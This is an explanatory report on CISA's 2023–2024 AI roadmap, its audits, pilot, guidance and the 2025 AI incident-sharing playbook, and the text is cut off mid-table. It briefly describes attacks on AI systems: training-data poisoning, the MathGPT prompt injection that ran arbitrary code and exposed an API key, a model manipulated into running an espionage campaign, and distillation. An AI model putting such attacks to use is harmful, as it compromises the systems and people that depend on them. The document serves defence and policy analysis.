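# CISA's 2023 Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence

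## What the November 2023 roadmap set out to do

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), defends the computer networks of the civilian federal government and helps the owners of critical infrastructure defend theirs. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, banking and telecoms, whose failure would harm the country. The US government groups them into 16 sectors. On November 14, 2023, CISA (2023) published the *2023–2024 CISA Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*, a plan for using AI in cyber defense, securing AI systems, and protecting critical infrastructure from attackers who use AI. The roadmap does not address whether an advanced AI system might pursue aims its makers never intended, which is the concern of AI alignment research.

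### What CISA can order and what it can only advise

Congress created CISA in 2018, and the agency serves as national coordinator for the security of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It can give orders only to civilian federal agencies, through binding operational directives. The U.S. Code defines such a directive as a "compulsory direction to an agency" and exempts national security systems. However, the DHS inspector general found in September 2026 that CISA has no power to make agencies carry out its directives, as Starks (2026) reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*.

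In 2023 CISA was writing a plan about systems that it mostly did not own, could not inspect at will and had no power to regulate. Companies own most of the country's critical infrastructure, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), and CISA can only try to persuade them. When it announced a directive on cloud security, CISA noted that the order applied only to federal civilian agencies and urged everyone else to adopt the same measures. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* notes that federal partnership programs often depend on whether private owners are willing and able to take part, invest and report incidents quickly. Reporting is mostly voluntary. As late as November 2026, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA, and a rule extending that duty to critical infrastructure companies was awaiting White House approval, according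 to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

### The executive order behind the plan

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his wide-ranging order on AI, on October 30, 2023, two weeks before CISA released the roadmap. CISA said the roadmap combined actions the order required with others the agency was adding on its own.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector 90 days to assess how AI might make that sector more vulnerable. They had to coordinate with CISA's director, who would consider risks that cross sectors. CISA also had to help the White House budget office develop its recommendations to agencies on outside testing of AI. The order gave some larger tasks to the secretary of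 homeland security, who heads CISA's parent department. The secretary had 180 days to complete a pilot project that used AI to find and fix flaws in government software, and to produce guidelines for infrastructure owners based on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CISA took up both tasks in its roadmap.

Biden's order also provided for making those guidelines compulsory, at least in part. The national security adviser and the budget director were to coordinate that work among the agencies with authority over each sector. Any new duties for companies would have come from those agencies, and CISA would have remained an adviser.

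### Three meanings of "AI security"

In the definitions at the back of the roadmap, CISA distinguishes three meanings of "AI security". The first is the use of AI for defense, for instance to detect threats or search for vulnerabilities. The second is the security of AI systems themselves, which attackers may want to break into, corrupt or copy. The third is the threat from adversaries who use AI as a tool, whatever they attack with it. Tampering with a bank's fraud-detection model falls under the second meaning. An example of the third is a criminal who uses a chatbot to write convincing emails to the bank's staff, which can happen even if the bank owns no AI.

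The roadmap did not always separate countering malicious use of AI from protecting AI systems. It put CISA's new AI partnership with industry under the heading of malicious use, but said the partnership would deal with threats and vulnerabilities "affecting AI systems". One of the outcomes CISA hoped for under that heading was also the protection of AI systems from manipulation. Readers who want to know what CISA planned to do about attackers using AI have to find those plans among the ones for protecting AI.

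### The premise that AI is software

CISA based the roadmap on the claim that AI systems are software and that, although they might differ from older kinds, "fundamental security practices still apply". The agency could therefore extend its existing programs rather than invent a new discipline. On a slide shown in 2024, CISA summarized the idea as "AI is Powerful Software".

The claim implies that manufacturers are at fault when software is insecure. CISA says earlier generations of manufacturers sold products without building security in and left their customers to cope. Its remedy is a principle it calls secure by design, which makes manufacturers responsible for the security of their products. An AI company following this principle would take responsibility for what happens to its customers, be open about flaws, and treat security as a top business priority from the start of development.

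There are good reasons to accept the premise. An AI model runs on ordinary servers, is protected by passwords, and sits inside programs that contain bugs, so an attacker who can steal an administrator's login doesn't need a more specialized method. The premise fits less well with adversarial machine learning, the roadmap's term for attacks that make a machine-learning system behave in ways its owner or operator did not intend. CISA's examples are manipulating the data from which a model learns, degrading its performance, and extracting sensitive information about the model. Someone who tampers with training data may leave the code intact, so a code review would find nothing wrong. CISA acknowledged this difference in part of one objective and in a definition that refers readers to longer discussions by NIST and the research organization MITRE. The rest of the plan relies on AI's similarity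 to other software.

### The five lines of effort

The roadmap has 24 objectives in five groups, which CISA calls lines of effort. Some objectives commit the agency to something an outsider could later check for, while others commit it only to "explore", "consider" or "engage".

Six objectives cover **CISA's own use of AI**. The agency would write workplace guidance on generative AI, adapt the NIST framework to its own needs, and set up an inventory of AI use cases to collect, review and rank the ways AI might serve its missions. An executive order of December 2020, listed in the roadmap's appendix, already required federal agencies to inventory their uses of AI and share the results with the public. CISA also promised a "safe and secure AI testbed" but didn't describe what it would test or who could use it. Other objectives were to respond to incidents involving the agency's own AI and to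 limit bias, including by checking the quality of training data. The last was to try out AI for cyber defense, including for finding flaws in critical government software, which is the task of the pilot project in Biden's order.

The most technical promises come under **assuring AI systems**, which also has six objectives. One concerns the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, an organization can use these lists to find which of its programs contain it. CISA would evaluate SBOM formats and tools "to confirm coverage of AI software". The objective's title, "Capture the breadth of AI systems used across the federal enterprise", describes a much larger task than checking whether a tool can handle AI.

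Another objective concerns coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw, the vendor and a coordinator such as CISA arrange a fix before anyone makes the flaw public. CISA planned an "operational test" that would take an AI vulnerability through this process, and it meant to get AI flaws into the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public catalogue of known software flaws. This trial comes closer than anything else in the roadmap to testing the premise that AI is software. A vendor can usually patch ordinary code, but may have to retrain a model if the fault lies in what the model has learned. It is then harder to tell when the flaw is gone and the finder can safely publish.

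The same objective promised "strategic guidance" on security testing and red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with particular attention to open source software. The roadmap includes two descriptions of red teaming. Biden's order defines AI red teaming broadly, as structured testing for flaws that include harmful or discriminatory outputs. In CISA's older sense, a red team tries to get into an organization's network and provoke a response from its staff and defenses. The roadmap also uses "assurance" to cover both confidence in a system's security and the broader demand that AI be ethical, unbiased and fair to its users, though the objectives themselves deal almost entirely with security.

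The remaining work on assurance was closer to CISA's usual work. The agency would assess the risks of AI adoption in critical infrastructure, discuss them with the owners, and bring AI into its existing secure by design campaign. It would also write advice on buying, building and running AI securely, and add some of that advice to its Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a common set of protections it recommends to all infrastructure operators.

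**Protecting critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI** had only three objectives, though it concerned the public most directly. The main addition was JCDC.AI, a group within the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies and other governments. JCDC.AI would focus on threats to AI systems and explore joint planning between AI providers and infrastructure operators. CISA would also share what it learned about AI-driven threats, publish material on emerging risks, and evaluate which methods of assessing and managing risk suited AI. The hoped-for results included a risk management guide and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated attack.

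Most of the five objectives on **work with other agencies, allies and the public** concern coordination within the US government. CISA would support a common DHS approach to AI, develop policy positions, align its strategy with the rest of the government's, and attend interagency meetings, which is an easy goal to meet. The international objective is more substantial, because it commits CISA to "co-develop and co-seal" security guidance with other federal agencies and foreign partners. Agencies from several governments put their names on such guidance, which gives it some weight with AI companies that sell in all of those countries and that CISA cannot compel to follow it.

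The four objectives on **AI expertise in the workforce** were to connect the experts CISA already had, recruit more, train the rest of its staff, and make sure the training covered law, ethics and policy as well as technical skills. CISA did not say how many people it would hire or train.

### How CISA proposed to measure success

CISA gave each line of effort one or more "representative outcomes" and a "notional measurement approach", but the measurement approach often does not match the outcomes.

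| Line of effort | An outcome CISA hoped for | CISA's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Own use of AI | Defenders stop threats before damaging intrusions occur | More "responsible uses of AI software tools" in CISA's work |
| Assuring AI systems | CISA spots risks as early as possible in AI adoption | More adherence to CISA's guidance on deploying AI software |
| Protecting critical infrastructure | AI systems are safe from manipulation and abuse | "Number of publications and engagements" that spread awareness of AI risks and of ways to manage them |
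| Work with others | Stakeholders align around clear guidance on AI security | Share of AI guidance and policy documents written with other US agencies and foreign partners |
| Workforce | CISA hires, trains and retains people with AI expertise | "Increased AI expertise in the CISA workforce" |

The measure for protecting critical infrastructure is the weakest, because it rises with every publication and meeting, even if no power company changes anything as a result. CISA's measure of its own AI use has the same defect, since the agency could double the number of AI tools it uses without stopping one more intrusion. The share of jointly written documents can rise because CISA writes fewer on its own. The workforce measure restates the goal without specifying how to gauge expertise.

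Adherence to guidance is a better measure because it reflects what people outside CISA do. But the agency has no general right to inspect companies, so it would have to rely on what they chose to tell it. Adherence also improves security only as far as the guidance is good.

None of the measures has a baseline or a target, and the objectives have no budgets or deadlines apart from the years in the roadmap's title. The missing deadlines are a little surprising, because several of the tasks CISA took from Biden's order had dates there.

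CISA anticipated part of this criticism. It wrote that its annual operating plans would include more specific measures of effectiveness, and it admitted that finding good ones "is challenging and will require an ongoing effort". In a rather garbled sentence, it seems to distinguish measures of performance, which record whether an agency did its work, from measures of effectiveness, which record whether the work made a difference. CISA was right that effectiveness is hard to measure. Security consists largely of preventing attacks, and because most companies need not report incidents to CISA, it cannot easily count even the attacks that do happen. Still, better measures were within reach for some of the work. For the pilot project, the Federal Register text of Biden's order already required a report describing the vulnerabilities that AI had helped to find and fix. Counting such vulnerabilities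 would have been a better way to measure the effectiveness of CISA's own use of AI than counting tools.

### How officials and the press presented the plan

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, introduced the roadmap in the press release *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She called AI "the most powerful technology of our lifetimes" and said it held immense promise and enormous risks. Her language was much more dramatic than that of the roadmap, which treats AI as one more kind of software to secure. Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security, described the roadmap as part of his department's wider work under the new executive order. CISA also promised in the press release to make recommendations on red teaming generative AI, while the corresponding objective in the roadmap covers AI systems and software in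 general.

Reporters mostly summarized the plan and quoted the two officials. Nextgov's *CISA releases roadmap to guide its AI efforts* (2023) described it as part of a "deluge" of AI policy that had begun with Biden's order. CyberScoop's *CISA roadmap seeks to protect critical infrastructure from AI* emphasized infrastructure and secure by design, and mistook JCDC.AI for a website. MeriTalk quoted an outsider, Matt Hayden, a former DHS official who was by then a vice president at the government contractor General Dynamics Information Technology. He praised the roadmap for defining CISA's role clearly and said it aligned strongly with his company's view.

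This early coverage did not criticize the measures. SecurityWeek's *CISA Outlines AI-Related Cybersecurity Efforts* quoted the promise of better ones, and Industrial Cyber's *CISA AI Roadmap focuses on managing risk, harnessing opportunities* reprinted the whole caveat, including its garbled sentence, without comment.

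## What CISA tested, assessed and published in 2023 and 2024

### The pilot of AI tools for finding flaws

From late 2023 to early 2024, CISA ran the pilot project that Biden's order required on using AI to find and fix flaws. Its report was due to the White House, through DHS, on July 26, 2024. CISA wanted to know whether products that use AI detect vulnerabilities more effectively than products that don't, according to *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, its fact sheet on the results. Some of the AI products were built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

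CISA narrowed the pilot so that it could learn something useful in the time available. It chose a task that was part of a service it already offered and that had a clear, testable definition of accuracy. It focused on newer kinds of AI product and accepted only those available by December 31, 2023. The team then worked both in a controlled environment and on security assessments of federal partners' networks. In a controlled environment, testers can know beforehand which flaws are present, so they can count the ones a tool misses. Nobody has a full list of the flaws on a working network, but testers can see how well the tool works with old equipment and unusual configurations.

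CISA concluded that AI was best used to supplement existing tools, not replace them. In some cases analysts needed a lot of time to learn the new features, for a gain that "may be negligible". Some AI tools were also unpredictable in ways that were hard to troubleshoot. This is a serious defect in a security tool, because if a scanner reports a flaw one day and misses it the next, its user can't tell whether someone has fixed it.

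The fact sheet names no products and gives no figures for flaws found, flaws missed or false alarms. Readers therefore can't judge how large any gains were, or whether the language models did better than older kinds of AI. CISA advises adding AI to existing tools but doesn't say which kind of product did better when the two were compared, so its original question is only partly answered. Although the order covered fixing flaws as well as finding them, the published results are only about finding them.

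The findings also concern products from 2023. CISA wrote that the tools were constantly improving and that it would keep testing them. By June 2026, officials had considered having CISA scan federal networks with Mythos, an advanced model for finding previously undiscovered flaws, according to *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026). By November, GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) listed detecting flaws in source code among the things defenders can do with generative AI.

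### An audit of CISA's own AI

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had meanwhile been examining the AI that DHS used for cybersecurity. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024) covers work that began in September 2022, so most of the report describes CISA's situation before the roadmap.

The auditors started with the department's 2022 inventory of AI uses, which listed 21. The two cybersecurity uses were both part of Automated Indicator Sharing, a CISA service through which companies and governments exchange information about cyber threats in real time. One tool, Automated Scoring and Feedback, added a score showing how confident the sender was that the information was accurate. The other checked submissions for personal information and flagged it for an analyst, who could remove anything unrelated to the threat.

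In July 2023 CISA staff told GAO that the scoring tool was not AI and that they did not understand how to get it off the inventory. It was still listed in November. DHS's technology office, which compiled the inventory, said it had included the tool because it met the broad definition of AI in the December 2020 executive order. The office had cut 79 submissions to 21, for instance by removing sensitive uses and pure research, but it left each agency to decide whether its systems were AI. The dispute is partly about how to define AI, since DHS described the tool as a "predictive model", which many people would call AI. Still, CISA and the technology office disagreed about half of the cybersecurity entries, and GAO reasonably doubted the reliability of the rest of the inventory.

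GAO then compared the tool for detecting personal information with 11 practices from its own framework for accountable AI. CISA had fully adopted four and partly adopted five. It had not adopted the other two, which were to document where the data used to develop the tool came from and to assess whether those data were reliable. Good test results are hard to interpret without that information. For instance, a tool developed mainly on American names and phone numbers might do well in tests that use similar data but miss foreign ones. CISA had not yet checked the quality of this tool's training data when it promised such checks in the roadmap.

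GAO made eight recommendations, seven of them to CISA's director, and DHS agreed to all of them. By January 2025 GAO had closed all eight as implemented. CISA set measures for the tool, including its rate of false detections, and wrote procedures for testing and monitoring it. It also defined responsibilities, recorded the sources of the data and assessed their reliability. DHS made an inventory manager in each of its agencies responsible for the accuracy of the entries. Most of the evidence GAO cites for these changes is new documents. These make the tool easier to oversee, but GAO's notes on the closed recommendations don't include error rates that would show whether it had become more accurate.

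In January 2025, DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 15 AI uses at CISA, out of almost 200 in the department. The list included systems that were inactive or not yet in use, but left out national security systems, most research and unmodified commercial products used for routine tasks, so CISA may have had more than 15. A year later DHS reported 238 uses in total, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), which gives figures for the border and immigration agencies but none for CISA.

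Accuracy remained a problem across the department. Nextgov also noted that in February 2025 the DHS inspector general found the department had at first left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting. GAO found in February 2026 that the latest inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But a revised version that July showed that an immigration translation tool, which DHS had previously listed as not yet deployed, had been in use since June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

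CISA's own use of AI was still fairly modest. MeriTalk reported that in November 2025 the agency's chief information officer said it had begun with back-office work and document summaries and now wanted to speed up penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system. Six months later, officials quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA boasts AI automation improvements to threat analysis, mission support* (2026) said the largest gains were in sorting security alerts. One described the agency as "still kind of in our infancy" and said it was struggling with old systems and colleagues attached to their spreadsheets.

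In August 2024, CISA appointed Lisa Einstein as its first chief AI officer. She had been its senior adviser on AI since 2023, and according to Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer*, she had helped write the roadmap and led the vulnerability pilot. Biden's order required several federal agencies to appoint such an officer, but not CISA. CISA said it created the post to "institutionalize" its efforts to govern its own AI and to help infrastructure owners adopt the technology safely. Axios reported that Einstein would set up an office for this work. The post later became vacant.

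### The risk assessments for critical infrastructure

CISA also coordinated the AI risk assessments that Biden's order required for each infrastructure sector. Nine federal departments and agencies had to submit 17 assessments to DHS by January 29, 2024, one for each sector and one for elections. CISA led nine of them, including those on chemicals, dams and information technology.

CISA gave the agencies a template and a list of three kinds of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. The third kind goes beyond the roadmap's three meanings of "AI security", because a badly designed system can damage a power plant without any attacker.

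All the assessments arrived, but they were incomplete. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2024), which has the same main title as the agency's February report, checks each assessment for six things that are basic under federal guidance.

| What GAO looked for | Fully done | Partly done | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes its method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identifies uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
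| Identifies potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluates the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identifies remedies | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Matches remedies to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

No assessment fully met more than three of the six criteria. The nine that CISA led each met three, so CISA did no better than most of the agencies it was coordinating. The assessment of government facilities was the weakest. It met two criteria and did nothing on the other four, which by elimination included identifying risks and remedies.

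The missing evaluation of risk was the most damaging gap. GAO defines the level of risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Only one assessment gave any likelihoods, and none combined likelihood with harm.

Suppose a water utility lists three risks: an employee might give away a password after receiving a convincing AI-written email, an attacker might tamper with the model that controls chemical dosing, or the customer chatbot might give out wrong information about bills. A manager who can afford only one remedy can't tell from this list which to choose. Now suppose the email fraud has a 50% chance of happening in a given year and would cost $400,000, the tampering has a 0.1% chance and would cost $50 million, and the chatbot error has a 90% chance and would cost $10,000. The chatbot error ranks first by likelihood alone, and the tampering ranks first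 by impact alone. Multiplying likelihood by impact puts the email fraud first, with an expected yearly loss of $200,000, compared with $50,000 for the tampering and $9,000 for the chatbot error.

The ranking depends heavily on the estimates. If the chance of tampering were 1%, its expected loss would be $500,000 and it would move to the top. This sensitivity is the best argument in the agencies' defense. Most of them told GAO that the uses of AI were changing quickly and that data on uses and risks were scarce, and CISA officials said historical data were scarce too. Nobody could have calculated the chance of an attack on a dosing model from past cases if there were hardly any. But the agencies could have ranked the risks roughly, for example as high, medium or low, and explained their reasons so that other people could challenge them.

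The assessments were even harder to use because they didn't match remedies to risks. Sixteen of them listed sensible precautions, such as backup systems, kill switches and tracking the sources of a model's data. One listed remedies for attacks that use AI but didn't link them to particular risks. At the water utility, tracking data sources might protect the dosing model but would not protect against the email.

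Much of the weakness in the assessments came from CISA's template, which did not cover likelihood, the level of risk or how to match remedies to risks. The assessments were weakest in these areas, and most agencies told GAO that they had followed the template. The agencies also blamed the 90-day deadline.

CISA held two workshops with the agencies in July 2024 and issued a new template in August. The template covered how to match remedies to particular uses of AI and suggested measuring risk with percentages or rankings. GAO judged it a clear improvement but found that it still did not fully address likelihood. According to CISA officials, a framework that DHS published in November on the roles of companies and government in infrastructure AI also did not fully address likelihood.

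GAO therefore recommended that DHS quickly complete its guidance and share it with all the responsible agencies. CISA had planned another workshop only for the sectors it led and had not told GAO whether the other sectors would get the results. DHS agreed and promised the additional guidance by March 31, 2025.

In February 2026 the recommendation was still open, and DHS had moved its estimated completion date to March 31, 2027. The department told GAO that a March 2025 executive order on state and local preparedness had led it to pause work on the 2024 presidential memorandum on infrastructure security, pending a broad review. It did not expect final guidance from that review before June 2026, and said agencies would then need more time to plan. The review could well affect which agencies have to assess what, but that does not clearly explain why a question about likelihood had to wait for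 it.

### Guidance for operators and developers

On April 26, 2024, before GAO had finished reviewing the 17 assessments, DHS published *Mitigating Artificial Intelligence Risk*, the guidelines for infrastructure owners that Biden's order had required. The guidelines drew on CISA's analysis of the assessments, in which agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, such as forecasting demand and monitoring equipment. CISA found that the sectors had mostly adopted AI for work that was already partly automated, and that they expected to use it for more complex functions later.

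The guidelines apply the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (govern, map, measure and manage) to infrastructure. Operators should assign clear responsibility for AI, identify where they use it and what could go wrong, test and monitor the systems, and then act on the most important risks. Under "govern", DHS tells leaders to take ownership of safety and security outcomes, an approach it calls "secure by design", in a passage quoted by Paganini on Security Affairs. The roadmap had used that term for the responsibility of product makers, and the guidelines extend it to the companies that buy and run the products. The guidelines are voluntary. Operators also have to rank the risks themselves, because the assessments behind the guidelines had not done so.

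CISA worked with foreign governments to write its main advice for AI developers. It published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in November 2023, less than two weeks after the roadmap, so work on the guidelines must have begun before the roadmap came out. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the document, including all the G7 members, Chile, Israel, Nigeria and Singapore. CISA describes it as guidance for providers of any system that uses AI, whether they build the system from scratch or on top of other companies' tools.

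The advice follows the life of a system:

- **Design:** Developers should teach their staff about threats specific to AI, work out how an attacker could harm the system, and consider security as well as performance when they choose a model.
- **Development:** They should check the suppliers of their software, models and data, keep track of these assets and protect them, and document how they made the system.
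- **Deployment:** They should control access to the model and the computers it runs on, prepare for incidents, and release the system only after testing its security.
- **Operation:** They should monitor the system's inputs and behavior, deliver updates securely, and share what they learn.

Much of this would apply to any software company, which fits the roadmap's premise that AI is software. The parts specific to AI mostly concern the data and the model.

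The US National Security Agency led work on a second, more technical guide, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published in April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It is for organizations that run AI systems developed by someone else. The guide advises them, before installation, to ask the developer which threats the system faces, secure the network around it, and use digital signatures or similar checks to confirm that nobody has altered the model. Once the system is running, it recommends restricting access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and logging the system's inputs and outputs. It also recommends evaluating the model again after an update, before relying on it.

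The advice on signatures is useful, but a valid signature shows only that the file has not changed since the developer signed it. If an attacker corrupted the training data before then, the developer will have signed a compromised model and the check will still pass. The buyer then has to rely on testing the model's behavior and on the care the developer took with its data.

Both joint guides are voluntary, though they at least spare AI companies a different set of recommendations in each country.

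The roadmap had promised "strategic guidance" on red teaming, and in November 2024 CISA published a blog post on the subject, *AI Red Teaming: Applying Software TEVV for AI Evaluations*. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The post argues that AI red teaming fits into the methods evaluators already use for software, and that they should build on those methods.

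## The January 2025 playbook for sharing information on AI incidents

### How CISA and its partners wrote it

On January 14, 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency, CISA released the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. It explains how companies can tell the agency and one another about flaws in AI systems and attacks on them. The playbook came out of JCDC.AI, the industry partnership that CISA had promised in the roadmap.

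JCDC.AI prepared for the playbook with two tabletop exercises. The first, in June 2024, brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, for four hours, according to CISA. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that CISA did not disclose the simulated incident, and that an agency official would say only that it explored "threats we are seeing now". CISA later offered the scenario on its web page *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The exercise's aims included learning how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages, and what they and the government need to tell each other during the incident.

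The second exercise took place in September 2024 at the San Francisco offices of Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models. It simulated an incident in financial services, and CISA used it to test a draft of the playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. About 150 people took part in the exercises. The playbook lists 21 companies as contributors, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

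The companies that CISA hoped would report incidents helped decide what the reports should contain, so they are more likely to be able to answer the questions. But a tabletop exercise can't show whether a company would report a real incident, because taking part in the exercise doesn't put its share price at risk.

### What counts as an AI incident

The playbook's working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident is an event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system without legal authorization. Because the danger need only be imminent, near misses count. The definition also covers other systems that the AI system enables or has created, and information stored on any of these systems. For example, stealing a model breaches its confidentiality, corrupting its training data damages its integrity, and flooding it with requests until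 it stops responding makes it unavailable.

This definition mostly covers attacks on AI, the second of the roadmap's three meanings of "AI security". It is a poorer fit for attacks that use AI, because a criminal can write malware with a chatbot without altering the chatbot itself. NIST made a similar distinction in slides on AI incident response, using the playbook's definition for attacks on AI and putting harm from misuse or malfunction in a separate category.

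Some cases are hard to classify. According to CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into carrying out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. The attackers interfered with the model's behavior, but the harm fell on the organizations they were spying on. A company could still report such a case because the playbook also asks for information on malicious activity and trends.

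CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) excludes AI safety (risks to human life, health, property or the environment), fairness and ethics from the playbook's scope. One event can still involve both security and safety. For example, if an attacker tampers with the model that controls chemical dosing at a water utility, the tampering belongs in a report to CISA, but the utility has to handle the danger to its customers through its own emergency procedures.

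All sharing under the playbook is voluntary. CISA imposes no requirements in it and leaves companies' existing legal duties as they are.

### From a company's report to CISA's response

Suppose a bank discovers that someone has tampered with its fraud-detection model. It first decides who may see its report, using the Traffic Light Protocol, a common set of labels for sensitive information. The labels range from "red", which restricts the report to the people who receive it directly, to "clear", which allows anyone to publish it. The bank also states whether CISA may attach the bank's name to the information.

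The bank then works through a checklist of nearly 60 items under nine headings. Many apply to any intrusion, such as how the attacker got in, which internet addresses were involved, when the activity occurred, and whether the attacker moved to other parts of the network. Others are specific to AI. The bank should give the model's name, version, architecture and source, say which outside systems the model could reach, and include any malicious prompt and the response that shows it worked. It should also estimate how many users the incident affected and how badly, describe any fix, such as returning to an earlier version of the model, and share anything it knows about the attacker, with its level of confidence.

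The list reflects CISA's premise that AI is software. A security team used to ordinary incidents would recognize most of the items, including the questions about changed file extensions.

No bank will know all of this on the first day, so CISA tells partners to share "early and often" and accepts incomplete reports. JCDC's partners can email the checklist or use CISA's encrypted web form, and companies outside the partnership can write to the same email address. The exception is any method of exploiting a flaw that is not yet widely known. CISA wants such methods sent through its coordinated vulnerability disclosure process, because an email that reached the wrong person could lead to attacks.

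When a report arrives, CISA checks the data and removes details that would identify the victims. It then adds context, for instance by connecting the bank's findings with other reports. Within the limits of the bank's label, CISA may circulate technical details so that other companies can block the attacker, publish an alert, or share the information with other agencies and foreign partners. The label lets the bank control who sees the information, but a warning that only a few people may read protects only their organizations.

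For some incidents, CISA goes beyond this routine to what it calls "enhanced coordination". The fact sheet sets no fixed threshold for this, and CISA decides as information comes in. It may then notify victims, help disrupt the attacker's infrastructure or offer its services, often with several organizations working at once.

The playbook's example is the December 2022 compromise of PyTorch, a widely used free toolkit for building AI models. An attacker uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository under the same name as a component of PyTorch's test version. Installation tools fetched the attacker's package instead of the real one, and it sent files from the affected machines to the attacker. A company that noticed this could clean up its own computers but could not know who else had installed the package. A central coordinator is most useful in cases like this, where the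 victims don't know about each other and all need the same warning.

### A completed checklist: the MathGPT incident

The playbook also includes a checklist filled in for a real 2023 incident involving MathGPT, a small public web application that answered mathematics questions. MathGPT sent each question to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which wrote a short program to solve it. MathGPT then ran the program. Someone found that they could make the application run code of their choosing by entering instructions in place of a question, a kind of attack known as prompt injection. According to MITRE, which keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI, this exposed the key that gave the application access to GPT-3. The attacker could have used up the application's budget or taken it offline, but instead told the developers, who blocked certain prompts and replaced the key.

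Much of the checklist is easy to complete from these facts. They include the type of attack, the model involved, the information exposed, the possible effects and the remedy. The finder described how the developers learned of the flaw, and the prompts serve as the technical evidence.

Even so, the completed version leaves some fields unknown and withholds the content of others. Such gaps are hard to avoid. The checklist includes questions about the model's training data and architecture, but MathGPT's developers only rented access to GPT-3 and had no inside knowledge of how OpenAI had built it. Most companies that use AI are in the same position, so fully describing an incident may take one report from the company that runs the application and another from the company that made the model. Questions about malware and the attacker's servers also have little relevance to an attack carried out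 by typing into a text box.

The MathGPT incident is easy to describe on the form because the attacker cooperated, the flaw was simple, and the developers could fix it without retraining anything. The tampered fraud model would be much harder to describe, since the bank might not know when the tampering began or which of the model's decisions it had changed.

### What the 2015 information-sharing act protects

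A company's lawyers may object to sending any of this information to the government. As CNAS explains, reporting a weakness could expose business secrets, attract antitrust scrutiny or lead to a shareholder lawsuit. The playbook addresses these concerns by citing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is often called "CISA 2015" but is separate from the agency.

Under the act, companies may share threat information with the government and with each other despite other laws that might forbid it. The government can't use what they send in regulatory enforcement, and the public can't obtain it through freedom of information requests. A company that shares information keeps its legal privilege and its rights in proprietary information. The act also protects companies from antitrust liability, and from lawsuits over information they send through a process that DHS has to run.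 In return, companies have to remove personal information, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes.

But the protection applies only to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", and CISA acknowledges in its fact sheet that information about AI is covered only so far as it falls into one of those categories. An internet address used in an attack is plainly an indicator, and a malicious prompt probably is too, since it shows how the attacker exploited a flaw. The checklist also includes lines for the model's architecture and training data, but descriptions of these seem less likely to qualify if they contain no information about the threat. A careful lawyer could tell the bank to leave those lines blank, although they are among the ones that distinguish an AI report from any other.

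Distillation is another doubtful case. In a distillation attack, a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Each question may look like normal use, and the competitor doesn't have to break into any system. CNAS wants Congress to protect the sharing of warning signs such as unusual patterns of queries. Michael Daniel, a co-author of that article, heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association through which security companies exchange intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but that the act would "absolutely" benefit from an update.

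Companies may need more than a good argument to volunteer information. CISA's fact sheet refers readers to official guidance on the act, but the version of that guidance that DHS issued in November 2025 does not mention AI, according to CNAS. Experts told GAO that insufficient data sharing was a key challenge for AI in cybersecurity. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that experts in the same study also saw uncertainty about liability as a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools.

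### Two lapses and a December deadline

The act was due to expire less than nine months after CISA published the playbook. Congress had given it a ten-year term and did not agree on a long-term renewal before that term ended.

| Period | Status of the act | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Until September 30, 2025 | In force | Original ten-year term |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed | No renewal |
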